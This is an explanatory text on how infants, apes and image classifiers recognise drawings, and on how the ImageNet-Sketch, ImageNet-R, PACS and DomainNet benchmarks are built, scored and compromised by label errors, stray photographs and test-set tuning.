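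Children take longer to understand what a picture is. Judy DeLoache and colleagues (1998) found that nine-month-olds tried to grasp objects in colour photographs. Babies of that age can tell pictures from objects, but they evidently did not know how to act on the difference. In another study that Bovet and Vauclair cite, an experimenter used photographs to show children where a toy was hidden. The 30-month-olds readily found the toy, but the 24-month-olds did not use the information. Two-year-olds can generally name familiar things in photographs, so they probably had trouble treating a picture as a source of facts about the room.

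Bovet and Vauclair find it paradoxical that infants can recognise pictures when some adults have difficulty doing so. They suggest that people may be born with the ability and lose it if they grow up without pictures. No study followed the same people long enough to show such a loss. The comparison is also uneven, because looking a few seconds longer at a new face is a far easier test than explaining an unfamiliar drawing to a foreign researcher.

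### Apes and line drawings

Apes offer a way of testing whether recognising pictures depends on a human culture of pictures, but the best-known case, a chimpanzee called Vicki, can't settle the question because she had lived among picture books. Two psychologists raised her at home almost like a child. She recognised most of the pictures she saw in books, including black-and-white drawings, and didn't try to pick the objects off the page. When she wanted a drink, she would point to a picture of one, say "cup", and wait for someone to fetch it. This suggests that she recognised the pictures and had some grasp of what pictures are for.

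Experiments with less experienced animals are more informative. Davenport and Rogers trained two chimpanzees and an orang-utan to look at an object and find its match by touch. They then replaced the visible object with a photograph, something none of the apes had seen before. The animals chose correctly at least 80% of the time from the start. In a later, similar experiment, four out of five chimpanzees also did better than chance with full-size line drawings, though they did even better with photographs.

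Winner and Ettlinger could not reproduce this result. Their two chimpanzees succeeded with real objects but performed at chance when a photograph replaced either the seen or the felt object. They suggested that the objects in the earlier study had differed in size, so an ape could succeed by choosing the bigger one. Both studies tested very few animals, so the question remains open.

Other species have particular trouble with outlines. Two rhesus monkeys that had learned to match objects to colour photographs could also use black-and-white photographs and silhouettes, but not outline drawings. In another experiment, four pigeons also failed with line drawings, while others mostly succeeded with photographs and silhouettes. But seven of eight pigeons in a different experiment did transfer what they had learned from round and angular objects to drawings. Simple shapes may be easier, or the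 birds may have used a cue that was still present in those drawings.

Bovet and Vauclair warn that the cues an animal uses often remain unknown. Pigeons that learned to sort photographs of human faces by sex relied on the brightness and texture of the skin, even though the shape of the face was more informative. Bovet and Vauclair also distinguish recognising a picture from confusing it with the real thing. A jumping spider that attacks a film of an insect responds appropriately to the image but probably doesn't know it is an image. Success at matching or sorting is therefore evidence about whether an animal recognises pictures, but only behaviour like Vicki's is evidence about whether it understands that they are pictures.

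### The child and the classifier

Hochberg and Brooks's boy was in a very different situation from a classifier trained on photographs and then tested on drawings for the first time, although the two cases can look much alike. The boy had spent 19 months among solid objects that moved. He had seen a shoe from every side and in different light, picked it up, and watched its outline change as he turned it. This gave him plenty of evidence about which edges belong to the shoe and which to a shadow or the carpet.

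ImageNet consists of separate photographs, which don't show how a shoe's outline changes as the shoe turns. A network trained on them has to infer this from many pictures, while the boy could learn it by turning one shoe over. If the network does badly on drawings, the cause may be this narrower experience rather than an inability to abstract.

In another respect the network has the easier task. The boy had to generalise from solid objects to flat pictures, and photographs were nearly as new to him as drawings. The network was trained only on flat pictures, over a million of them, and has to generalise only from one kind of picture to another.

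The scores aren't comparable either. The judges had only eight names to choose from, far fewer than the number of classes in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Either benchmark would count the boy's "dog" for a horse as an error, even though it was close. His success is evidence that a child with long experience of real objects can name some simple drawings without lessons, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system that has learned only from still photographs.

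## How ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are built and scored

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain only test images, so a classifier has to learn ImageNet's classes from other data. Its score depends partly on where the test images came from and how many classes it could choose among.

### Collecting ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues wanted a sketch test as large as ImageNet's own test set. The sketch collections they knew of covered far fewer classes, with seven in PACS, 125 in Sketchy and 345 in Quick, Draw! So they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, and limited the results to black and white. They started with 100 pictures per class and deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 per class, and added flipped and rotated copies where fewer were left.

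The copies add no new drawings. A classifier that recognises a sketch will usually recognise its mirror image too, so a class with 25 good sketches and 25 mirror images of them is effectively a test of about 25 drawings.

The paper and the dataset's own page, *ImageNet Sketch*, both give a total of 50,000 images, with 50 for each of 1,000 classes. But TensorFlow, a software library that distributes the dataset, lists 50,889, as do Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' results for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, also fit the larger figure. Their counts add up to 6,123 correct answers, and they report an accuracy of 12.04%, which implies a total of nearly 50,900 images. Some classes must therefore have more than 50 images.

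When Hendrycks and colleagues later reused these drawings, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, for which the search had returned the wrong pictures. These faults have little effect on the overall score. A class of 50 images is 0.1% of the test, so getting all of them wrong lowers the score by a tenth of a point.

### Collecting ImageNet-R

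Hendrycks and colleagues searched for images, mainly on the photo-sharing site Flickr, by combining class names with words for a medium, such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also returns pictures with no lighthouse, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, picked out the ones that showed one. Graduate students then checked that each remaining image was labelled correctly and showed objects from only one class.

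ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because some things rarely appear in art. There are plenty of pictures of strawberries, for example, but few of radiators. Other classes would have been too hard to label. ImageNet separates Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers, which are hard to tell apart even in photographs, and a cartoonist may not have had either breed in mind. Leaving out very similar classes makes the labels more reliable and wrong answers more clearly wrong. But the selection also means that ImageNet-R mostly tests broad distinctions between things people like to draw, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can recognise radiators or tell similar terriers apart.

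ImageNet-R also includes the ImageNet-Sketch line drawings for its 200 classes, except for faulty drawings. At about 50 per class, that could be up to 10,000 images, or a third of the test. A model that gained nine points on those drawings and nothing on the other images could therefore gain as much as three points on ImageNet-R. Researchers often report both scores side by side, but because the tests share images, a rise in both is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise on two independent tests would be.

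Some benchmarks keep only images that a particular model misclassifies, as ImageNet-A, an earlier set of photographs covering 200 ImageNet classes, did with ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filtering for ImageNet-R, so its difficulty comes from the renditions.

### Choosing among 200 classes or 1,000

A classifier trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 scores, but only 200 of those classes can be correct on ImageNet-R. The usual solution is to ignore the other 800 scores. If $s_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on image $x$, and $R$ is the set of 200 classes, the prediction is

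$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c\in R}\, s_c(x)$$

This can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a classifier sees an ink drawing of a porcupine and gives these scores, which are invented:

| Class | Score | In ImageNet-R? |
|---|---|---|
| Echidna | 0.41 | No |
| Porcupine | 0.27 | Yes |
| Sea urchin | 0.12 | No |
| Beaver | 0.05 | Yes |

The classifier mislabels a porcupine as an echidna when all 1,000 classes are available, but labels it correctly when limited to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, which don't include echidnas. This restriction can only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, because if the correct class has the highest score of all 1,000, it also has the highest score among the 200.

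Limiting the available classes can have a large effect even on photographs. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested a ResNet-50 on ten crops of each ImageNet validation photograph from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, a different list from ImageNet-R's. With all 1,000 classes available, the network misclassified all ten crops of 10.1% of the photographs. When Guo limited the same network to the 200 classes, the figure fell to 3.3%.

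ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a classifier has to tell similar terrier breeds apart. The classes also include duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and Guo treats 14 pairs of classes as equivalent. With 50 images per class, those pairs account for about 1,400 sketches. A classifier that recognised every object but chose at random within each pair would lose about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

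Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time on ImageNet-R and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet-Sketch. AlexNet's 12% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore 120 times chance. Because the chance levels differ, comparing a model's scores on the two tests doesn't show which kind of picture is harder for it.

The evaluator also has to match up the class numbers. TensorFlow labels ImageNet-R images with numbers from 0 to 999, as in ordinary ImageNet. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* looks up the position of each of the 200 classes in the list of 1,000. A program that numbered the 200 classes from 0 to 199 and compared those numbers with a 1,000-class output would mark nearly every correct answer wrong.

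### How wording changes a zero-shot score

In zero-shot classification, the evaluator decides what to call each class. If $u$ is CLIP's list of numbers for the image and $v_c$ is its list for the caption of class $c$, the score is usually their cosine similarity:

$$s_c(x)=\frac{u\cdot v_c}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

Changing the captions can therefore change the answer even though the model and the image stay the same.

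Consider a sketch of a boxer, the breed of dog. The word also means a sportsman, and a caption that says only "a photo of a boxer" may be closer to pictures of men in gloves. In this invented example, adding a few words corrects the answer:

| Caption | Boxer | French bulldog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a …" | 0.21 | 0.24 | French bulldog |
| "a sketch of a …, a breed of dog" | 0.29 | 0.27 | Boxer |

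Using the word "sketch" in the captions raised both similarities, but the prediction changed because the similarity for "boxer" rose more than the one for "French bulldog". If every caption's similarity had risen by the same amount, the order of the classes would have stayed the same.

Evaluators often write several captions for each class and average the resulting lists of numbers, which makes the score less dependent on one phrase. They still have to decide whether the captions should name the medium. "A sketch of" accurately describes almost every image in ImageNet-Sketch, but it gives the model information about the medium that an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't get. On ImageNet-R the same phrase would be wrong for a plush toy or an embroidered lobster. An evaluator who tries twenty phrasings on the test images and reports the best score has, in effect, used those images to tune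 the model.

Zero-shot scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same class names and captions. A difference of a point or two between two CLIP models may come from differences in wording.

### Accuracy, gap and effective robustness

Raw accuracy on ImageNet-R doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the medium or from the classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues also report the gap between the error rates on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-200.

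ResNet-50's error rate is 56 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. Comparing ImageNet-R with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the error is about 24%, would give a gap of only 40 points, because the 200 classes are easier than the full thousand.

The table shows results for ResNet-50, two variants of it, and ResNet-152, a larger network in the same family. One variant uses adversarial training, which means training on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. The other adds self-attention, a component that helps the network relate distant parts of an image.

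| Model | Error on ImageNet-200 | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training has by far the smallest gap in the table but the worst recognition. Its error on renditions is 4.7 points higher than the plain ResNet-50's, or about 1,400 more mistakes on 30,000 images. The gap shrank only because the error on photographs more than tripled, and a program that guessed at random would have no gap at all.

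The gap can also mislead by growing when a model improves on both photographs and renditions. Self-attention slightly reduced errors on both, but the gap grew from 56.0 to 56.2 points because errors fell slightly more on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues count the larger gap against self-attention. ResNet-152 is the only one of the three alternatives that does clearly better on renditions and also has a smaller gap.

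Both measures leave open whether a model does better on renditions than its skill with photographs would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, address this with effective robustness. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted test. Effective robustness is

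$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted-test accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. For example, suppose standard models with 93% accuracy on ImageNet-200 typically reach 40% on ImageNet-R. A model with 93% and 45% would have an effective robustness of 5 points, while one with 93% and 40% would have none, however respectable 40% may sound.

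To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness. They fitted a straight line after putting both accuracies on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and so stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. If a shifted test had only some of ImageNet's classes, ordinary accuracy was measured on those same classes, as it is with ImageNet-200 for ImageNet-R.

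Effective robustness can be positive for a model that has become worse, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted-test accuracy when a technique is added to a model. They think a useful technique should be positive on both. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training has a relative robustness of −4.7 points. They found a similar conflict in a test using video frames that look nearly identical to people but confuse classifiers. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness there, but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

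The seven natural shifts in that study did not include ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so anyone who applies the measure to renditions has to fit a new baseline. Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted theirs to ResNets trained on different amounts of ImageNet, rather than to dozens of different designs. Their effective robustness values may therefore differ from other researchers' just because the baselines differ.

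Effective robustness is harder to interpret for zero-shot models. A CLIP model that has not trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs is at a disadvantage on ImageNet's test compared with standard models, which have. Its lower accuracy there lowers the score that the baseline predicts for it on renditions, which makes its effective robustness look higher. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with ImageNet rather than special skill with drawings.

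### Photographs among the renditions

Both datasets contain some photographs, which classifiers trained on photographs label much more accurately. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted 1,000 images from each dataset by hand, again mainly by texture. They found 49 natural images, 937 renditions and 14 ambiguous cases in ImageNet-Sketch, and 22 natural images, 859 renditions and 119 ambiguous cases in ImageNet-R.

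An ambiguous picture may still belong in ImageNet-R, which deliberately includes tattoos and sculptures. Under the labelling rules, a tattoo counts as ambiguous if the hand or back it is on is clearly visible, and a sculpture counts as ambiguous if there are real objects around it. The labels were also quick judgements, since one annotator sorted 750 to 1,000 images an hour, or roughly one every four seconds.

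Mayilvahanan and colleagues then ran their sorting programs on the complete datasets. At the normal setting, the programs classed 3.7% of ImageNet-Sketch as natural, close to the hand count. They classed 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, more than four times the hand count of 2.2%. Even at a strict setting, meant to select only clear cases, they classed 3.6% of it as natural. The programs were trained on general web images and probably misclassified some textured renditions as photographs, so the hand count is the better guide to the number of natural images.

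The size of the correction depends on how many of the images in ImageNet-R are photographs. If ResNet-50 recognises these photographs as well as those in ImageNet-200, removing them would lower its accuracy from 36.1% to about 34.8% if they make up 2.2% of the images, or to about 30% if they make up 9.8%. In either case the network still does far worse on renditions than on photographs, but the larger correction would be bigger than many of the improvements that researchers report.

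Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made cleaned versions, keeping only the images that their programs confidently classified as renditions. A CLIP model trained only on web photographs averaged 22.0% on seven rendition sets before cleaning and 17.8% after. For a model whose training data included 13 million renditions, the average hardly changed, from 40.5% to 40.8%. Stray photographs thus seem to raise scores most for models that have seen few drawings, which are the models for which the test is most informative about transfer to a new style.

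The photographs don't account for all of the four-point drop, because the cleaning also removed many other images. It left 34,564 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and 15,847 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R. The programs discarded almost half of ImageNet-R to remove a few hundred photographs, including about 40% of the images that the annotator had labelled as renditions. The remaining pictures probably have flatter, simpler textures on average, so besides having fewer photographs, the cleaned test may be harder.

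### Wrong labels

A good sketch can have the wrong label, in which case a classifier loses a point for naming the object correctly and gains one for predicting the incorrect label. Guo's November 2026 audit gives some idea of how common this is, but it mostly covers sketches chosen because a model had failed on them.

The audit examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops of each image. About half come from ImageNet and the rest from ImageNet-Sketch and other test sets. Guo asked two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels of a random sample. Each model saw the image with its label and a few alternatives, all with dictionary definitions. Both models judged 30.5% of the sample's 275 non-ImageNet images to be mislabelled. Of those 275 images, 180 came from ImageNet-Sketch and only eight from ImageNet-R,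 so the figure is almost no use for judging ImageNet-R's labels.

One person also labelled 200 of the 275 images without seeing the judges' answers. This annotator could decide on 143 and considered 41% of those mislabelled, including 34% of the 96 sketches. The judges probably did not overstate the error rate, although a single annotator who found more than a quarter of the images unclear is not a reliable standard. When Guo extended the judging to all the images from outside ImageNet, both models classified 36% of the sketches as mislabelled.

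None of these rates applies to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole. A model is marked wrong on an image if the image is hard, but also if the label is wrong, so keeping the failures collects bad labels. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the original set, $f$ the share of all images that survive the selection, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

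$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo measured the effect by applying ImageNet-Hard's selection rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, whose labels Volkov and colleagues had checked. Of those labels, 11.1% were wrong. The rule selected only 3.3% of the photographs, and 53.6% of these had wrong labels. The formula then gives a $c$ of about 16%, meaning that the rule selected about 16% of the wrongly labelled photographs, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A wrong label therefore made a photograph about nine times as likely to be selected.

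The audit gives a rough minimum for label errors in ImageNet-Sketch. Sketches made up 30% of the sample, so ImageNet-Hard probably contains about 3,300 of them, or 6.5% of ImageNet-Sketch. If 36% of those have wrong labels, around 1,200 images are mislabeled, or a little over 2% of the dataset. The full figure could be considerably higher, because the audit did not cover the sketches that CLIP got right at least once. An error rate of a few percent hardly matters for AlexNet, which fails on 88% of the sketches, but it can hide differences between models that make few mistakes.

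Correcting labels seems to change scores more than rankings. Guo rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, accepting the corrected classes as well as the original ones. The best model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 55.5%, but no model in the top ten moved by more than one place.

Effective robustness was more sensitive to the corrections. For 22 zero-shot models, the average on ImageNet-Hard rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points, which would change the conclusion from worse than expected to better than expected. This reversal depends on corrections that the two judges chose from alternatives an image-text model had helped propose. On the ImageNet half, where people had made the corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

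## PACS, DomainNet and tests that hold out one style

Unlike ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and DomainNet supply training images in several styles, which lets a researcher decide exactly which style to leave out.

### Where the images came from

Li, Yang and colleagues introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because they thought existing tests were too easy. Those tests treated different collections of photographs as different domains, and people can usually collect more photographs if they need them. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarcer, so a model that can recognise them without training on them is more useful.

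PACS has 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. Li and colleagues chose these seven classes because several existing collections shared them. The photographs come from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and the paintings and cartoons from Google Images. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

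Li and colleagues give no estimate of label errors. Annotators are unlikely to confuse classes as distinct as guitars and giraffes, but such distinct classes also make the test easier. A long neck is enough to identify a giraffe, and random guessing is right 14.3% of the time.

DomainNet is much larger, with 345 classes in six domains. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected five of the domains by typing a class name and a style, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing irrelevant results. Two people checked each image, and the researchers kept the 423,500 of 1.2 million that both accepted. The sixth domain is 172,500 doodles from the game Quick, Draw!, 500 for each class.

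These parts add up to 596,000 images, but a table in the paper gives 569,010, perhaps because someone swapped two digits. Later users of the dataset often quote 586,575.

Double-checking labels catches careless mistakes but not those caused by ambiguous class names. DomainNet has 838 paintings labelled "nail", more than it has of dogs, but only 23 sketches of nails. A search for "nail painting" probably returned many pictures of manicures, and two annotators could reasonably agree that a painted fingernail is a nail. Class sizes are also very uneven. "Toe" has 407 infographics and 12 paintings.

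A smaller dataset, Office-Home, has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes its four domains as art, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. The art domain mixes sketches with paintings and ornaments, so a model's score on it doesn't separately measure how well the model recognises line drawings.

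### Training on three styles and testing on the fourth

The usual procedure for PACS is leave-one-domain-out testing. With sketches as the held-out domain, it works like this:

1. Set aside all the sketches.
2. Split the photographs, paintings and cartoons into a large training set and a small validation set. Li and colleagues used a ratio of nine to one.
3. Take a network that has already trained on ImageNet, give it seven outputs, and continue training it on the three styles together.
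4. Use the validation images to choose settings, such as how long to train.
5. Measure the network's accuracy on the sketches.
6. Repeat the procedure with each of the other domains held out, and average the four scores.

The simplest way to carry out the third step is to ignore the differences between domains and look for one set of parameters $\Theta$ that works for all of them:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac{L_1(\Theta)+L_2(\Theta)+L_3(\Theta)}{3},\qquad L_d(\Theta)=\frac{1}{|D_d|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_d}\ell\big(f(x;\Theta),y\big)$$

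Here $D_d$ is the set of labelled training images in domain $d$, $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor prediction, and $L_d$ is the average penalty in that domain. Averaging within each domain first keeps the largest domain from dominating. This is ordinary training, which is the baseline for more specialised methods.

The procedure measures something different from a test that follows training on photographs alone. Before the network is tested on sketches of horses, it has trained on photographs, cartoon horses in flat colours and painted horses with visible brushwork, so it has evidence that the texture of a coat is an unreliable cue. Many of the cartoons also have drawn outlines, which makes sketches less unfamiliar. A good score on sketches therefore shows that the network found cues in three styles that still work in a fourth, but not that photographs would have been enough.

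Li and colleagues' AlexNet, trained in the ordinary way, reached 54.1% accuracy on held-out sketches and 87.7% on held-out photographs. They also proposed a method that gives each training domain its own version of the network, made by adding domain-specific adjustments to a shared core. For an unseen domain, the method uses only the core. It raised average accuracy over the four domains from 67.1% to 69.2%, although accuracy on paintings fell slightly.

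Peng and colleagues designed DomainNet for a somewhat easier problem called domain adaptation, in which the model may train on unlabelled images from the test domain. Their baseline didn't use those images. It trained on the other five domains together and averaged 32.9%:

| Held-out domain | Accuracy of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 51.9% |
| Clip art | 47.6% |
| Paintings | 38.1% |
| Sketches | 33.7% |
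| Doodles | 13.3% |
| Infographics | 13.0% |

Their best adaptation method raised the average to 42.6%, but on doodles it scored 6.3%, less than half the baseline, even though it had trained on unlabelled doodles.

These figures look much worse than those for PACS partly because DomainNet has more classes. Random guessing is right only 0.3% of the time, and Peng and colleagues found that every method they tried lost accuracy as they increased the number of classes from 20 to 345.

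### Ordinary training against specialised methods

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, often using different networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under the same conditions. Their software, DomainBed, ran all nine on seven datasets, including PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. They gave each method 20 random combinations of settings for every held-out domain, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so the margins of error included luck in choosing settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

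The table compares their ordinary training on PACS with the earlier results.

| Held-out domain | Ordinary training, AlexNet (Li and colleagues) | Specialised method, AlexNet (Li and colleagues) | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 63.3% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| Cartoons | 63.1% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| Photographs | 87.7% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| Sketches | 54.1% | 57.5% | 79.1% |
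| Average | 67.1% | 69.2% | 85.7% |

The specialised method added about two points to the average, while a newer network and better ordinary training added nearly 19. On sketches the gain was 25 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute their strong results to the larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means altering training images at random. They cropped and flipped the images, shifted their colours and turned one in ten grey. The colour changes discourage a network from relying on colour, so the ordinary training also gave it some preparation for changes of style, such as sketches.

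The specialised methods start from different ideas about what should stay the same across domains. CORAL pushes the network's internal features to have the same averages and correlations in every training domain. Another method gives more weight to whichever domain has the most errors, and a third trains on blends of images from different domains. When the settings for every method were chosen in the same way, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over the seven datasets.

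On PACS, CORAL scored 86.0% and ordinary training 85.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Some specialised methods did worse than ordinary training. The one that emphasises the hardest domain scored 33.7% on DomainNet, against 41.2% for ordinary training. But blending images raised accuracy on Office-Home from 67.5% to 69.0%, more than the margins of error would explain.

An older method might also improve with a better network and more tuning, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't claim to have refuted the earlier papers. They also questioned whether datasets like PACS pose a realistic problem, pointing out that someone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few cartoons. That is a good objection to PACS as a practical test, but it matters less for finding out what a network can learn from other styles.

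### Choosing settings without looking at the test

A researcher who trains 20 versions of a network has to pick one to report. Picking the version that does best on sketches inflates the score, and the sketches are no longer properly held out because they influenced the choice. Some earlier papers didn't include the selection method, so readers couldn't rule out that it relied on the test images.

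Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing:

- **Validation on the training domains:** pick the version with the highest accuracy on the validation photographs, paintings and cartoons. This assumes that whatever works best on those will also work best on sketches.
- **Cross-validation by domain:** for each combination of settings, train once without photographs, once without paintings and once without cartoons, and test each network on the style it missed. Then retrain on all three styles with the best settings.
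- **Oracle selection:** pick the version with the highest accuracy on a separate portion of the sketches.

If $f_\lambda^{-d}$ is a network trained with settings $\lambda$ on every training domain except $d$, cross-validation picks

$$\hat{\lambda}=\arg\max_{\lambda}\;\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\mathrm{acc}_d\big(f_\lambda^{-d}\big)$$

where the sum runs over photographs, paintings and cartoons.

Ordinary training on PACS averaged 85.7% accuracy when its settings were chosen by validation on the training domains, 83.3% with cross-validation and 87.1% with oracle selection. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than the improvement from Li and colleagues' specialised method. Researchers could therefore appear to make progress by running the same method and choosing its settings differently.

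Surprisingly, cross-validation did worst, even though it most closely imitates the real task, possibly because it finds the best settings for training on two styles and then uses them to train on three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to run a benchmark, even though they allowed each method only 20 looks at the test domain. They recommend that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers state clearly if they used the test domain.

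*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds didn't reproduce its published results, because they generated different combinations of settings from the original. This makes the exact figures harder to check, but it isn't evidence that the specialised methods were better.

### How the choice of training styles changes the score

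If a PACS score measured a general ability to handle new styles, the choice of training styles shouldn't matter much. We can check this with results from *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026), which reports tests of networks trained on each possible pair of PACS domains and tested on the other two. The table rearranges the results for ordinary training by test domain.

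| Test domain | Highest accuracy | Middle | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.3% (art and cartoons) | 98.4% (art and sketches) | 80.7% (cartoons and sketches) |
| Art paintings | 92.5% (cartoons and photographs) | 91.9% (photographs and sketches) | 88.9% (cartoons and sketches) |
| Cartoons | 83.0% (art and sketches) | 74.9% (art and photographs) | 74.1% (photographs and sketches) |
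| Sketches | 74.4% (cartoons and photographs) | 74.2% (art and cartoons) | 69.8% (art and photographs) |

Training on art and cartoons gave nearly perfect accuracy on photographs but only 74.2% on sketches. Accuracy on sketches seems to depend mainly on whether the training images include cartoons. It was about 74% with cartoons and either of the other styles, but under 70% without cartoons. For photographs, paintings seem to matter most, perhaps because many keep the shading and colours of a real scene.

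The 80.7% on photographs is odd, because the same network did better on paintings, and photographs are the easiest test in every other case. The two figures may be swapped in the paper, but even then accuracy on photographs would be only 88.9%, about ten points lower than with either of the other pairs.

Cheng and Li don't say which network they used on PACS, whether it was pretrained, or how many times they ran each test, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Training on two styles also gave them a higher score on paintings than DomainBed got from training on three, which suggests that the two studies used different networks or test images and their scores aren't comparable.

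Their own method keeps only the parts of a network's internal representation that seem both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. It averaged 91.4% over the six pairs, compared with 83.5% for ordinary training. A gain of almost eight points would be a clear exception to the DomainBed result, but without repeated runs and details of the tuning, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the method.

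The next table shows how training on a single style affects ResNet-101's accuracy on DomainNet, using results from Peng and colleagues. The last column gives its accuracy after training on other images from the test domain.

| Test domain | Trained on photographs | Trained on clip art | Trained on sketches | Trained on doodles | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 52.2% | 47.0% | 4.1% | 80.1% |
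| Clip art | 48.4% | – | 46.9% | 7.0% | 69.3% |
| Paintings | 49.4% | 37.5% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 66.3% |
| Sketches | 38.8% | 41.0% | – | 8.3% | 60.7% |
| Infographics | 22.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% | 0.9% | 34.5% |
| Doodles | 6.4% | 11.1% | 10.9% | – | 66.8% |

Training on clip art prepared the network slightly better for sketches than training on photographs did, even though DomainNet has an average of only 141 clip-art images per class, compared with 508 photographs. Sketches and doodles are both line drawings, yet a network trained on doodles recognised only 8.3% of sketches, and one trained on sketches recognised only 10.9% of doodles. Training and testing on doodles gave an accuracy of 66.8%, so the network could learn to recognise them, but they have little in common with the other domains that it could use.

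ResNet-101 got only about a third of infographics right even after training on infographics, so much of the difficulty must come from the images or labels themselves. An average over all six domains combines this kind of difficulty with the difficulty of changing style.

### Whether the held-out style is really unseen

Li and colleagues, like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, started with networks already trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The 97.8% score on held-out photographs is therefore very weak evidence of how well the networks handle unseen styles. Li and colleagues themselves call photographs the least useful domain to hold out.

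Sketches are a fairer test, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that ImageNet's training set contains roughly as many renditions as PACS has images, although they are spread over 1,000 classes. The training data of a model such as CLIP can include millions of renditions, so holding out the 3,929 sketches in PACS does almost nothing to make sketches unfamiliar to the model.

A classifier can also learn about other styles from artificial training images. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses learning from one labelled domain. It uses a text-to-image model to produce extra training images, and adjusts the model to favour images that the current classifier gets wrong. Reference images for each class keep the generator from producing pictures of something else. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but the generator had already learned from a very large collection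 of captioned images, so the classifier can learn from it about styles outside the one labelled domain.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) examines whether pretraining leaks information about the test images. It compares fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network on the training domains, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. When the network had been pretrained on labelled images, linear probing did better on the held-out domains. This would make sense if the pretrained network already had features that suited the test images, and fine-tuning on other styles damaged them.

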